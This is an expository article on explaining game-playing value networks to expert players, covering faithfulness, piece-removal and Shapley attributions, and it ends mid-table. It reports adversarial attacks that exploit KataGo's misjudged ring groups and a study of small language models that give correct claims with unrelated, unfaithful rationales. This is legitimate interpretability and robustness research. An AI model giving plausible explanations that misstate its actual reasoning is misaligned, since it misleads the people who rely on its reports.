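# Explaining game-playing value networks so that expert players can learn from them

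## What a value network computes, and what it leaves unsaid

Computer programs play Go and chess far better than people do. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Korean Go professional Lee Sedol in 2016. Today's strongest programs judge positions with a value network, a neural network that takes a board position and estimates how likely a side is to win. This number is called the value estimate. Strong players train and prepare with these programs, but the estimate comes with no explanation. A small field of research tries to explain these estimates in a way that could teach experts patterns nobody had taught before.

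### How a program chooses a move

DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, is the simplest program to follow. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a single neural network with two outputs. The first is the value v, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The second is the policy, a probability for each legal move before any look-ahead. Here, "value network" means the part of the network that returns v.

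Training starts from random play. The program played 44 million games against itself in chess and 21 million in Go. Each game ends with a result z of −1, 0 or +1, and training adjusts the network to reduce the squared error (z − v)² on positions from those games. It also shifts the policy toward the moves that the program's search favoured. The network gets no other instruction apart from the rules of the game. No human term such as "weak king" appears in the training target, so the network need not represent positions in the terms a textbook uses.

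The policy alone could already pick a move, but the program looks ahead first. Its tree search grows a tree of possible moves and replies, and each pass down the tree (a playout) adds one new position. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the rule for KataGo, an open-source Go program on the AlphaZero model. At each position on the way down, the search follows the move with the largest

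V + 1.1 × P × √N_total / (1 + N)

where V is the average estimate over the positions already examined beyond that move, P is the policy's probability for it, N counts the earlier playouts through it, and N_total counts those through all the moves available there. Suppose the search has made 100 playouts at some position. For an untried move with a policy probability of 0.05 the second term comes to 0.55. With a probability of 0.001 it comes to 0.011, and the move may wait a long time for its first look. As N grows the second term fades, and the average V decides.

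In match play, AlphaZero makes the move with the most playouts. The search returns a main line, the sequence of best moves for both sides, found by following the preferred move and the preferred reply down the tree.

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source re-implementation of AlphaZero for chess. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) places it at the highest level of computer chess. Stockfish, which *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) calls the strongest chess engine (a chess-playing program), has a different design. Its network is small enough to evaluate a position in under a microsecond on an ordinary processor, and its search uses minimax: White looks for the move that leaves White the best score after Black's best reply, Black does the same for its own side, and this repeats down the tree of possible moves. In the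 2017 match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, which did not yet have a neural network, AlphaZero examined about 80 thousand positions a second and Stockfish 70 million.

The Elo scale measures the playing strength of people and programs. A player rated D points above an opponent is expected to score 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) of the available points, with a draw counting as half a point. That is 76% for a gap of 200 and 91% for a gap of 400. Only gaps between ratings have meaning, and the gap between Stockfish and people is now too wide to measure. Stockfish's developers explain in their FAQ that people would first need at least a handful of draws and wins against the program.

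### One estimate on several scales

Suppose the value network gives White a win probability p of 0.73. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, convert such a number into an advantage score, the natural logarithm of the odds:

advantage score = log(p / (1 − p))

For p = 0.73 the odds are 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, and the logarithm is about 1.0. An even position scores 0, and a position equally bad for White scores −1.0. (AlphaZero's v converts first by p = (v + 1)/2. In chess the result is an expected score, with a draw as half a win.)

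The conversion matters to anyone who wants to divide the estimate among its causes, because contributions to a probability can add up to more than 1. If three good features each added 0.2 to an even position, White would win with probability 1.1. The advantage score has no upper limit, so effects can be added on that scale instead. The first full point raises White's win probability from 0.50 to 0.73, and the second raises it to 0.88.

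Chess programs traditionally give their score in centipawns, hundredths of a pawn, and a score of +100 once meant an advantage worth one extra pawn. Lichess, a free chess website, turns Stockfish's centipawns into a win percentage with a curve based on real games, p = 1/(1 + e^(−0.00368 × centipawns)). Solved for centipawns, that curve is the advantage score multiplied by about 272, so the two scales differ only by a constant:

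| Win probability | Advantage score | Centipawns on the Lichess curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | −1.0 | −270 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.73 | 1.0 | +270 |
| 0.88 | 2.0 | +540 |
| 0.95 | 2.9 | +800 |

Stockfish defines the score differently. Once a neural network took over the evaluation, the centipawn was no longer tied to the value of a pawn, and its meaning drifted. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (2022) reports that the score corresponding to a 50% chance of winning, when Stockfish played itself, rose from 113 centipawns in June 2020 to 167 in July 2022. The developers therefore fixed +100 as the score at which Stockfish wins half its games against itself. Nearly all the other games are draws, so the expected score is about 75%, whereas the Lichess curve puts +100 at 59%. The two conventions look even further apart at 0.00, where Lichess shows 50% and a recalibration in Next Chess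 Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) puts the draw rate at 98.7%. The meaning of a centipawn score therefore depends on who is assumed to be playing.

### The estimate before search and after it

A program produces at least two estimates for the same position, and people often quote one as if it were the other. The value network computes the first in a single pass, without playing out any moves. The second comes after the search and is the one a player normally sees on the screen.

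How a program's final score relates to the network's estimates depends on how the program searches. AlphaZero scores a move by averaging the network's estimates over all the positions it searched after that move. Silver and colleagues suggest that individual errors tend to cancel in such an average, while minimax passes the largest errors up to the top of the tree. Under plain minimax, the final score is the evaluation of a single position at the end of the main line. An explanation of that score would have to cover both that future position and why each side should play toward it.

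The two estimates can differ sharply. As Press and Golubev point out, a side may be well ahead in material and still lose to a forced checkmate. If the network's evaluation doesn't account for the mate, it will show a clear advantage for that side until the search finds the mate. For this reason, the older Stockfish's developers trusted the raw evaluation only in "quiet" positions, with no captures or checks pending.

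An explanation may reasonably target either the network's own estimate or the estimate after search, and published methods differ on which they use. Zhou and colleagues explain the value network alone, leaving out policy and search, by their own account to keep the problem simple. Because the network is a fixed function, an experimenter can take a stone off the board, run the network again and see what changed. However, the resulting explanation covers only the evaluation before search, which may change that evaluation before the program moves. Schut and colleagues use both the network and the search, because each plays its own part in deciding the move. Press and Golubev start from Stockfish's searched continuations and ask which ideas separate the good outcomes from the bad, but they say they do not measure whether those ideas reproduce the engine's internal reasoning. A correct explanation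 of why the network rates a position highly can therefore differ from a correct explanation of why the program played a particular move.

### What a player means by a pattern

Go players learn to recognise the forms that stones make on the board, which Zhou and colleagues call "shape patterns". Beginners learn one called the empty triangle, in which three connected stones of one colour bend around a corner and the point inside the corner is empty. In the open, this shape touches seven empty points, while three stones in a row touch eight. A group is removed from the board when it has no empty points left next to it, so the row is a little safer with the same number of stones. Players therefore learn to avoid the empty triangle unless the position gives a special reason to play it. Because they can recognise the arrangement and know its consequence, they can apply the pattern in games they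 have never seen.

In chess the nearest equivalent is a motif, a nameable feature that is either present or absent. One example is a passed pawn, which has no enemy pawn ahead of it on its own file or the adjacent files. Chess players also think in plans. Schut and colleagues define a plan as a deliberate sequence of actions that serves one or more concepts, where "deliberate" means there is an underlying reason.

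Chess programs used to contain such terms explicitly. The version of Stockfish that AlphaZero beat in 2017 evaluated a position using handcrafted features, including material, pawn structure, king safety and possession of both bishops. It multiplied each by a weight and added up the results, so anyone could look up how much of the total came from king safety. The developers removed this evaluation from the code in August 2023. The neural network that replaced it does not break its score down this way, but it was about 250 Elo points stronger, according to the Stockfish documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*, a post on Lichess.

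The player is left with a win probability and a line of moves. The win probability doesn't identify a pattern, since very different positions can share the same value. White may stand at 0.73 in one game because a black group is about to die and in another because of small gains all over the board. KataGo's network also predicts the final score and which side will own each point of the board. Wu added those outputs to speed up training, but his reasoning applies to people too. A network that learns only from wins and losses gets no direct signal about which part of the board it misjudged, whereas the ownership target locates the error. Ownership predictions thus give a player location information that the win probability lacks, but the player would still have to work out the reasons behind them.

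A main line contains more information, but it is still not a pattern. Schut and colleagues print part of AlphaZero's calculation for a position in which most players would capture with the rook on h5. AlphaZero moved its queen to c1 instead. The line continues for another fourteen half-moves (Kg7, Re1, Qe5, Rc2 and so on), with a few side branches, and ends with the assessment that White is better. The researchers state the idea, which is to regroup White's pieces on the other wing, in their own sentence above the moves. A player who memorised the line would know what to do in this one position if the opponent followed it. The line doesn't show which features of the position made the regrouping work, or which could change without spoiling it.

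Players have nevertheless picked up ideas from programs by watching them. On move 37 of the second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo made a move so strange that its team put the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000, a figure Press and Golubev take from a 2016 account by DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. The move surprised Lee and the commentators, and Schut and colleagues note that people still discuss it as an example of knowledge that only a machine had. People had to work out any reasons for the move themselves afterwards.

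Observers had more evidence to work with for AlphaZero's advance of the rook's pawn, because it recurred. AlphaZero often pushes its h-pawn to h6 when the opponent's king has castled kingside. In one of the games that Silver and colleagues published, AlphaZero, playing White, played h4 on move 31, h5 on move 36 and h6 on move 42. A white pawn on h6 covers g7, a square that a castled king might need. Stockfish, playing Black, never moved its king again after castling and lost on move 60. Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan, who studied AlphaZero's games for a 2019 book, explained the habit as a way to restrict the king. Their explanation makes good chess sense and fits the games, but a list of moves cannot show whether AlphaZero's value network responds to the restricted king or to something else that tends to come with it. Schut and colleagues raise a related worry that people who distil patterns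 by hand see the machine's play through concepts they already have, and may miss the ones they lack.

Viswanathan Anand, five times world champion, described the problem from a player's perspective in a 2026 interview with Lichess. He said that with an engine's suggestions a player can be 60% of the way into an unfamiliar opening but will probably lack many of the details and finesses. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) quotes another passage, in which he said that players can no longer argue with the engine. They can still disagree with it, he thought, "but we have lost the ability to explain why". In February, in NDTV's *Deep Understanding Of Data True Differentiator In Modern Chess* (2026), he had complained that a player who meets 20 or 30 new computer conclusions every day has to make sense of them somehow. It would be easy enough to write a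 convincing story for each conclusion, but the story would help the player only if it were also faithful, meaning that it correctly described what the program's output depends on.

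## Why an explanation that teaches must be faithful

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. They wrote about programs that process language, but their definitions also apply to programs that play board games. They give the example of a text generator trained on human-written explanations and then attached to a model. Its output will tend to sound convincing because it learned from convincing text, but the training doesn't guarantee that the output describes how the model reached its answer.

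To teach a player, an explanation needs two more properties. It should be true of the game, meaning that the pattern has the claimed consequence when both sides play well. It should also be usable, so that a player can spot the pattern in a new game and use it to choose a move, without a computer and with the clock running.

### Four properties, one at a time

Suppose a value network gives White a win probability of 0.73 in some Go position. The number is high because the network rates a large white group as safe. The network is wrong, and with best play Black captures the group and wins. Each of these invented explanations has one of the four properties and lacks the other three:

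- Only faithful: a printout of 20,000 of the network's internal quantities, with the weight each one has in the estimate. The printout describes the computation correctly, but no player would find it convincing or could apply it in a game, and the verdict it supports is false.
- Only plausible: "White's stones work well together, while Black's are cramped." Many players would nod at this. In this position, though, Black's stones are not cramped, the estimate does not depend on them, and the comment names no shape to look for next time.
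- Only true: an analysis of several thousand variations which proves that Black wins by one point. The network's estimate depends on none of it. The key moves look absurd to strong players, and nobody could memorise the analysis or carry it over to another game.
- Only usable: "The side with an even number of stones on the edge of the board is winning." Anyone can count the stones and play accordingly. But the rule is nonsense, no player would believe it, and the network does not follow it.

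Each property needs its own check. Players can report whether an explanation convinces them and test whether it is usable by trying it in games. Nobody has solved Go, so the best available check on truth is usually a long search by a strong engine. Checking faithfulness requires experiments on the network itself. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human judgement as a test of faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also rule out comparison with answers that people consider correct, because it rewards an explanation for matching what the model should do rather than what it does.

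### The case for faithfulness, step by step

Zhou and colleagues, who extract shape patterns from KataGo's value network, want players to learn "accurate and verifiable knowledge, rather than specious intuitive analysis". Go is so complex, they argue, that groundless explanations arise easily and will misguide players. Combined with the distinction between faithful and plausible, their case runs as follows:

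1. An expert consults the network for patterns that it has learned and people have not.
2. People judge how plausible an explanation is by what they already believe about the game.
3. Choosing explanations for their plausibility therefore favours old patterns, and it offers no protection against new patterns that are false.
4. In Go, one or two stones can reverse the result, so a pattern that is slightly wrong can mislead badly.
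5. Researchers should therefore test explanations against the network before anyone teaches them.

A club player who keeps losing groups to well-known tactics may learn a lot from a familiar explanation, as long as it is true. The argument here concerns professionals, who can learn from the network only if it has something to add. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a head start of two handicap stones. A computer estimate put his chance of winning the deciding game at 99% when it began. Yet he said afterwards that he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently even with that head start.

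Some of that strength comes from search, so it does not prove that the network holds unknown patterns. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, rate KataGo without search as comparable to a top-100 European player. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, put the threshold for superhuman play at only 64 visits (roughly equivalent to playouts) per move. If so little search is enough, the network probably contributes judgements that professionals lack, though this does not show that anyone can put those judgements into words.

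People judge plausibility largely by prior belief, but experts can change their minds. A professional who thinks a move looks ugly can play through the replies and discover that it works. Doing so tests whether the move is good, and a rating of how convincing an explanation sounds doesn't include that test.

Selecting explanations by plausibility can remove most of the new patterns without making the remaining new ones more likely to be faithful. Suppose, for illustration, that a method produces 100 explanations, of which 80 restate old patterns and 20 propose new ones, and only 5 of the new ones are faithful. Suppose also that expert readers accept 90% of the old patterns and 10% of the new ones, and cannot tell which new ones are faithful. They will accept 72 old patterns and, on average, 2 new ones. New patterns fall from 20% of the collection to under 3%, and on average three quarters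 of those that remain are still unfaithful. Readers with some ability to spot the faithful ones would do better, but Jacovi and Goldberg's argument gives little reason to expect this ability, at least when readers see only the explanation.

In a ladder, one of the first tactics a Go beginner learns, the defender has only one move that tries to escape, and the attacker has only one that continues the threat. Each exchange shifts the same shape diagonally across the board until the defender reaches the edge and loses the stones, or meets a friendly stone and escapes. An escape usually leaves the attacker in a disastrous position. A single stone on the far side of the board can decide whether "White can capture here" is true, so an explanation that describes only the local shape will be wrong in some games.

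Not every approximate pattern is harmful. Players use the rule against empty triangles all the time, even though it has exceptions. The harm depends on how often the missing condition matters and how much the player loses when it does. A player can tolerate a rough rule about an inefficient shape more easily than one about whether forty stones are alive.

### Checking the pattern against the engine

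A practical player might say that faithfulness doesn't matter because the engine is always available to test claims. If someone claims that White should cut in a certain shape, the player can set up ten positions containing that shape and see whether the engine recommends the cut. If it does, what the original estimate depended on hardly matters.

This objection is partly right, because an explanation can be wrong about the network and still describe a real pattern in the game. Sadler and Regan's explanation of AlphaZero's use of its rook's pawn could teach a player to restrict the enemy king even if the network was responding to something else.

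However, this check can miss exceptions. Suppose the cut works only because of a distant stone, and that stone is present in 90% of the positions where the shape occurs. If the player tests ten of these positions at random, there is a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) that all ten contain the stone and the player sees no exception. A faithful explanation of the estimate would include the stone if the estimate depended on it. Tests of usefulness could also expose the exception, given enough fresh positions, but someone has to choose positions where it might appear.

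An engine can also confirm a verdict without confirming the reason for it. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained small language models to write a rationale followed by a claim that another program could verify. An extra objective trained the models to encode the verifier's answer in their internal states while they processed the rationale. When KataGo was the verifier, a simple classifier could identify the correct one of ten win-rate ranges from those states 81% of the time. In a similar test on computer code, the same kind of measurement reached 98.6%. The explanations in that test were fluent and contained correct structured claims, but they described unrelated algorithms. The experiment shows that a model can give a correct claim with a wrong reason, but the models were tiny by current standards, so it cannot show how often larger ones do this.

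Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an extreme case in which a tool highlights words in a text and presents them as the basis of a model's answer. The tool highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users will learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and will perform better, even though the highlights don't show how the model reached its answers. A chess tool could do the same with pieces, and its users would make better decisions while it was switched on without learning anything about chess. A player's success while using an explanation is therefore poor evidence that the explanation taught them anything.

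### When the network is wrong

When the network's estimate is mistaken, a faithful explanation of it will teach the mistake. The best-documented examples come from KataGo. Wang and colleagues trained a second program purely to beat KataGo, by having it play against a fixed copy. Amateurs can beat this attacker, but it got KataGo to build a large group of stones that closed into a ring, and then captured the whole ring. KataGo lost 97% of the games when it searched with 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which the researchers consider it much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million visits, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

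For most of such a game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network passes information around the ring of stones but cannot detect when that information returns to a point it has already covered. The network would then count the same liberties (the empty points next to the group) several times and rate the group as very safe. A faithful explanation of the 99% would have to include something like "this large ring of stones is safe", and a player who learned that would lose games that amateurs win.

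KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with ring-shaped groups, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. According to a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, the network's predictions for many such positions shifted dramatically within two months. The original attacker almost stopped winning, but researchers retrained attackers against the new networks, and these found other versions of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues also tried two defences of their own. They alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, and they built a new Go program around a vision transformer instead of the kind of convolutional neural network KataGo then used.

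| Program under attack | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Ring | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
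| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | Final ring attacker | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

More search reduces KataGo's losses to the ring attacker but does not reliably prevent them. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the project by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the attacker's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% when KataGo used 4,096 visits to 27% when it used 65,536. These percentages are also little evidence of how KataGo performs in ordinary games, because they measure what a specialised opponent can force, and rings are rare in normal play.

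The "gift" attack is more worrying for anyone who wants to teach from the network, because the shape involved is common. KataGo gives away two stones in a situation where it would normally recapture one. In the attacker's version, the superko rule forbids the recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position, and one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, reported that the raw network's predictions in these positions did not change when he changed the superko rule. His best guess is that the network overgeneralises from ordinary games, where similar shapes appear fairly often and the gift is harmless. A faithful lesson from the network would be that giving up the two stones is harmless, which is correct in almost every game but wrong in those where the superko rule decides the result.

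Since these experiments, AI Sensei has switched its game-analysis service to KataGo's new transformer network, according to its post *Transformers are here*. The table covers only older networks, so it doesn't show how the new one handles rings. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025) proposes a transformer-based design to remedy AlphaZero's difficulty with patterns that need a view of the whole board. But Tseng and colleagues' transformer lost most of its games to the ring attack, so a new architecture may not remove the weakness.

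Such errors also occur without an attacker. In KataGo's first year, its developers tested it on problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713. Many players consider this the hardest Go problem ever composed. According to a blog post from the trading firm Jane Street, earlier programs almost completely failed to understand it, and so did KataGo at first. They missed many key moves because the shapes were unusual, and the fights required more precision than their general knowledge provided.

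The developers then trained KataGo for a week, with about 70% of its practice games starting from the problem or its variations. It rediscovered one of the strangest moves in the human solution only in the last few days. By the end it had confirmed most of the surprising tactics people had found, and it proposed three new moves in the main line. The best human analysis had Black winning by 3 points, but KataGo now estimated that White would win by 1 or 2. Early human study seemed to support the new moves. But the retrained network was still badly overconfident or underconfident in some lines, and in others it needed tens of thousands of playouts to settle on what seemed to be the right move. A player given a faithful explanation of KataGo's estimate would have learned opposite things about this problem before and after that week.

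Ordinary updates can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) compares KataGo's latest opening analysis for a 9×9 board with the 2024 version. Most lines that the older version rated as draws stayed draws, but the evaluations of some variations changed sharply.

An explanation for players therefore needs a separate check that it is true of the game. A second engine provides only a limited check, because engines that learned in similar ways can share a blind spot. The attacker trained only against KataGo also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but a Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team learned the attacker's method from the game records and beat Leela Zero with it by hand.

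The attacks are also a reason to want faithful explanations. If an explanation correctly attributes a 99% estimate to the safety of a ring, an amateur can look at the ring and see the error. A plausible story about White's strong centre would hide it. Wang and colleagues looked for the error inside the network by comparing two positions that differed by one stone, which broke the ring. KataGo's activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, but a few channels diverged strongly at layer 26. Training on ring positions changed those channels in much the same way as breaking the ring did. The researchers caution that the root cause may lie in earlier layers. Still, the comparison gives developers a place to look, which a plausible story about the centre would not.

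### When the full account is unreadable

Even if the network made no mistakes, a completely faithful account might be too long or too strange for anyone to use. In 2021 the AI researcher Daniel Filan challenged people to know everything that the best Go program knows about Go, as a concrete exercise in understanding neural networks. He named KataGo as the best publicly available target. Someone who succeeded should be able to predict how the program would respond if an opponent mirrored its moves, without testing it. They should also be able to write a new program that played like the original without copying its parameters.

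Many of the replies questioned what "know" could mean here. One person suggested that much of the program's knowledge might be a weighted sum of 20,000 board features, with weights that predict winning best but have no shorter description. The same person pointed to chess endgame tables, which list the correct result of every position with only a few pieces left, but it is not clear what understanding these tables would involve beyond knowing the procedure that built them.

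Another proposal was to test whether people could predict the program's every move. This would be even harder than playing as well as the program, because two equally strong networks whose training started from different random numbers will often choose different moves. A person would have to learn the quirks of one training run as well as what the network learned about Go. Filan accepted that finding a satisfactory definition was part of the problem and thought success would take a massive effort.

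Some replies described more modest goals. A question-answering system could explain any particular move on request, so that nobody had to hold all the program's knowledge at once. Or researchers could try to compress the important parts into a one-year course for professionals. One respondent expected the challenge to be nearly impossible unless explanations built on what the particular learner already knew, instead of being meant for anybody. In coaching, too, a professional might need only the one condition that makes a familiar shape fail, while a beginner would have to learn the shape first.

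A faithful explanation can also be short and still teach nothing. Go networks have trouble judging ladders, so KataGo's developers added separate, ordinary code that works them out and passes the result to the network as an input. If asked why the network rates certain stones as lost, a researcher could truthfully answer that the ladder input marks them, but this doesn't explain how to work out a ladder.

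Jacovi and Goldberg think strict faithfulness is probably unattainable, because an explanation approximates the model and so loses information, and the two will always differ on some inputs. They propose measuring degrees of faithfulness instead. A method might be faithful enough for one model or task and not for another, or reliable only within a certain range of inputs. This standard is reasonable for a Go player, because an explanation of a corner shape has to be accurate in positions where that shape might arise but need not cover the rest of the network.

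Measuring how faithful an explanation is requires assumptions about what reasoning is, and Jacovi and Goldberg find three behind the existing tests. The first is that two models reason alike if and only if they give the same outputs, so an explanation that can make predictions should reproduce the model's. In Go, the result of this test depends heavily on the positions chosen, since a theory that treated every ring as safe could match the 2022 KataGo closely and still be wrong about the game. The second is that similar inputs with similar outputs involve similar reasoning, so an explanation should not change when the position and estimate barely do. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. A researcher who assumes this can remove the stones that an explanation marks as important and expect the advantage score to change,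 or remove the others and expect it to stay the same. But in a ladder, the distant stone matters only because of the stones at the other end of the board, so their contributions are not independent.

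## Crediting the estimate to single pieces

Strong players have long studied positions by imagining them with a piece missing. Chess authors such as Mark Dvoretsky encourage the habit because it clarifies what matters. An engine can do this numerically by evaluating the position, removing a piece, evaluating the resulting masked board and recording the change in evaluation. That change is a simple attribution, a share of the output credited to one piece.

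Researchers who explain image classifiers often measure how the output responds to a slight change in each pixel. This works less well for board games, since a piece is either on a square or not. Schut and colleagues said they developed a different method for AlphaZero partly because saliency maps, which highlight the important parts of an input, are generally unsuited to yes-or-no inputs. Removing whole pieces avoids this problem and works on any engine that returns a score, even if the researcher cannot see inside it.

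### Removing one piece at a time

In *PAWN*, Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026) did this for about 534,000 positions from games that grandmaster-level players played in 2023. They removed the pieces other than kings one at a time and had Stockfish 17 evaluate the boards, which gave them 12.3 million piece values. With the median pawn set to 1, a knight was worth 3.3, a bishop 3.5, a rook 3.8 and a queen 5.1.

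The values for knights and bishops match those in chess books, but the books put a rook at about 5 pawns and a queen at 9 or 10. Tang and colleagues suspect that the scale of Stockfish's score causes the mismatch, because Stockfish's developers now tie the score to the chance of winning. A side that has lost a knight is usually losing already, so any further loss changes that chance less. The numbers correctly reflect how Stockfish's score changes, but a player who concluded from them that a queen is worth five pawns would give up queens for far too little.

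A piece's value also depends heavily on the position. The researchers trained a second network to predict the removal values from the whole board, with an average error of 0.65 pawns. It predicted 4.5 pawns for a black bishop on g7 when White's pawns blocked its diagonal, and 9.5 when the bishop was helping to attack c3. A simpler network, whose only inputs were the piece and its square, predicted 5.4 in both cases.

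About 1% of the values could not be computed, in some cases because removing the piece left an illegal position. If a rook shields its king from check, removing the rook can leave the king in check on the other side's turn. Tang and colleagues also acknowledge a more serious limitation, which is that the method treats each piece independently. If two defenders guard the same mating square, removing either one changes little, so both look unimportant even though removing both would lose the game.

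### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, is meant to solve this by considering each piece with every possible combination of the other pieces. If the pieces are added to an empty board one by one, each addition can change the score. A piece's credit is the average change from adding it, taken over all possible orders.

A toy example has three white stones. The empty board has an advantage score of 0. Stone 1 alone scores 0.2, stone 2 alone 0.1 and stone 3 alone 0. Stones 1 and 2 together score 0.3, stones 1 and 3 score 0.2, and stones 2 and 3 score 0.1. But all three stones together score 1.5.

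| Order of arrival | Stone 1 adds | Stone 2 adds | Stone 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.6** | **0.5** | **0.4** |

The three credits add up to 1.5, the score of the full board, and Shapley values always have this property. Removing one stone at a time from the full board would instead give 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, which add up to 3.9.

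Nobody needs to list the orders one by one. For n pieces, the credit of piece i is

Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every set of the other pieces, |S| is the number of pieces in the set, and v is the score of the board with only those pieces on it. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the pieces in S arrive before i.

Stone 3 matters only when stones 1 and 2 are both present, and then it raises White's win probability from 57% to 82%. This adds 1.2 points, an effect of the three stones together that researchers call an interaction. The Shapley value gives each stone a third of those points. The resulting credits of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 make stone 3 look only a little less useful than the others, and a reader can't tell from them how much of each credit came from the interaction.

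### Shapley credits for a chess engine

*Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) applies this idea to chess using SHAP, a framework for estimating Shapley values. Its main engine, Stockfish 17.1, searches each masked board for up to 0.1 seconds, so the credits explain the engine's score after search.

The kings are never removed. A board with only the kings is a draw, so White's win probability is 0.5. The credits divide the difference between 0.5 and the estimate for the full position. When removing pieces creates an illegal position, Spinnato gives the move to the other side. If the position is still illegal, he scores it as 0.5. Some of the values used to calculate a credit may therefore come from a position with the wrong side to move, or be the default 0.5 instead of an evaluation.

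The number of masked boards doubles with every piece besides the kings. There are 16,384 with 14 such pieces, and more than a billion with the 30 in the starting position in chess. Spinnato evaluates at most 10,000 masked boards per position. He considers 14 pieces a manageable upper limit, which takes about five minutes on his machine. This limit excludes most opening positions, where professionals do much of their work with engines.

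He also converts all scores to win probability with the Lichess curve, because engines represent forced mates with arbitrarily large centipawn scores. As a result, a piece can get less credit merely because its side is already far ahead. Suppose each of two white rooks is worth 500 centipawns. Adding the first raises White's win probability from 50% to 86%, but adding the second raises it only from 86% to 98%.

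Spinnato's examples are easy to follow. In one, a black rook hemmed in by pawns contributes 0.32 to Black's side, while White's freer rook contributes 0.56 to White's. In another, a white pawn on f4 gets a credit in Black's favour because removing it lets White give checkmate in several of the masked positions. In a third, a pinned black queen ranks as the worst piece on the board, and the white bishop pinning it ranks as the second best. Spinnato also compared Stockfish with Leela Chess Zero on a position from a game between Stockfish and AlphaZero. Both evaluated the position as better for White, but Stockfish gave much more credit to White's rook on f6 than Leela did.

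These are well-known themes, and Spinnato judges several of the credits correct because they match what chess players already believe. The examples therefore show that the credits can be plausible. He does not test whether players learn from them and leaves a controlled study with learners to future work.

### Highlighting the pieces behind one move

An older method explained the choice of a move instead of the estimate. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, discuss a position in which Stockfish plays a bishop to b6 and traps Black's queen and rook. White's own queen on d1 has no part in the tactic. But removing it makes White's whole position worse, so methods that measure the overall change highlight it anyway. Puri and colleagues wanted to highlight only the pieces that matter to the chosen move. Their method, SARFA, scores each piece in four steps:

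1. Remove the piece and get the engine's score Q for every move that is legal both before and after.
2. Convert the scores into shares that add up to 1, by dividing exp(Q) for each move by the sum over all moves. Call the fall in the chosen move's share Δp. If the removal hurts every move equally, Δp is zero.
3. Leave out the chosen move and compare how the other moves share the total before and after, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D. This is a measure of the difference between two distributions, and it is zero when they are identical. Set K = 1/(1 + D).
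4. Give the piece the score 2KΔp/(K + Δp), which is low if either K or Δp is low.

For example, a piece with Δp = 0.6 and D = 0.25 scores 0.69. If removing the piece changes the relative probabilities of the other moves much more, so that D = 4, the score drops to 0.30.

To test the method, the researchers asked three experts rated above 2200 to mark the important pieces in 100 chess puzzles and took the majority view. SARFA's scores separated marked from unmarked pieces with an accuracy of 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that SARFA finds the pieces experts consider important. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a method would score lower for highlighting a piece that all three experts had overlooked, even if Stockfish's move depended on it.

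Puri and colleagues also gave fifteen puzzles to forty players rated between 1600 and 2000. Some puzzles came with no map, and others came with a map from their own method or one of two rival methods. Greydanus and colleagues' method measures the overall change in value or policy, while Iyer and colleagues' method measures the change in the chosen move's score.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
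|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 78 seconds |
| Puri and colleagues | 72% | 67 seconds |
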